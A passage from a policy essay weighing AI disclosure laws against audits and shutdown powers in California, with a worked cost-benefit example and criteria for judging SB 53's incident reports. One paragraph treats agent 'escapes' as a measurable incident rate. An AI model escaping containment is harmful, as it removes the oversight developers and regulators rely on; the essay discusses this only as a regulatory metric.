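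Others want one national standard. Government Technology reported that a 2025 federal budget bill included a moratorium on state AI regulation. Its sponsors argued that a patchwork of state laws would be costly. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies* notes that the ten-year ban failed that July. Congress could try again, and a federal law that required only transparency could block California's standards if it overrode state law. Newsom wants Congress to adopt his framework or treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

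California legislators could also reasonably worry about driving Anthropic and OpenAI away. The state attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to those two companies, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. In coverage of the proposals, neither company has threatened to leave over them.

AEI's more general argument for transparency is that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A standard written for today's test environments might be useless in two years. The agencies' answer is to let verifiers update the tests while the state sets the goals, which would help if the state also reviews the goals often. Ziosi and colleagues share AEI's worry about early rules but also think California needs fuller incident reports and a response to AI self-improvement.

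Whether to give disclosure more time depends partly on how easily the state could drop an audit requirement that proved unnecessary. Suppose audits would cost 100 a year and prevent harm of 250 a year if the danger is real, and there is an even chance that it is. Requiring them permanently is worth 125 − 100 = 25 a year, or 125 over five years. If perfect reports would show within a year whether the danger is real, waiting for them is worth nothing in the first year and 0.5 × 150 = 75 in each of the next four, or 300 in total. But requiring audits now and dropping them if the reports show no danger is worth 25 + 300 = 325.

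Waiting therefore makes sense only if the law would be hard to repeal and the reports would be informative. If officials learned nothing from the reports, a year's delay would lose 25 with no offsetting benefit. Under SB 53's current definition of an incident, officials would probably learn little from another year of reports. If California does wait, widening that definition first makes more sense than leaving the law unchanged.

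### What would settle the question in California

The strongest support for the evidence generation claim would be state standards based on something officials could have learned only from developers' filings. For example, the summaries of internal risk might show that one kind of automated research causes most of the problems, and the legislature might then restrict only that kind. The claim would also be stronger if the January summary revealed serious incidents that no company, victim or journalist had already made public.

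The best sign of voluntary improvement would be fewer escapes per hour of agent run time at companies facing no new rule, but nobody currently has to publish the figures needed to calculate that rate. Developers also expect legislation, so a fall in 2027 might reflect the threat of a law. The fall would be more convincing if it continued after a bill had failed.

Critics of disclosure would be right about California if the legislature passed the faster incident reports, dropped the standards and shutdown powers, and treated the problem as solved. Records of the negotiations would show whether opponents had offered more reporting in exchange for less control. The critics would have a weaker case if the whole package failed because of federal law or the state's budget, since disclosure would not have replaced the standards and shutdown powers.

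The audits due in Illinois from 2028 will offer another check on whether developers' reports to states leave out serious incidents. If auditors find no such omissions, supporters of transparency will have better grounds for saying that reports were enough.
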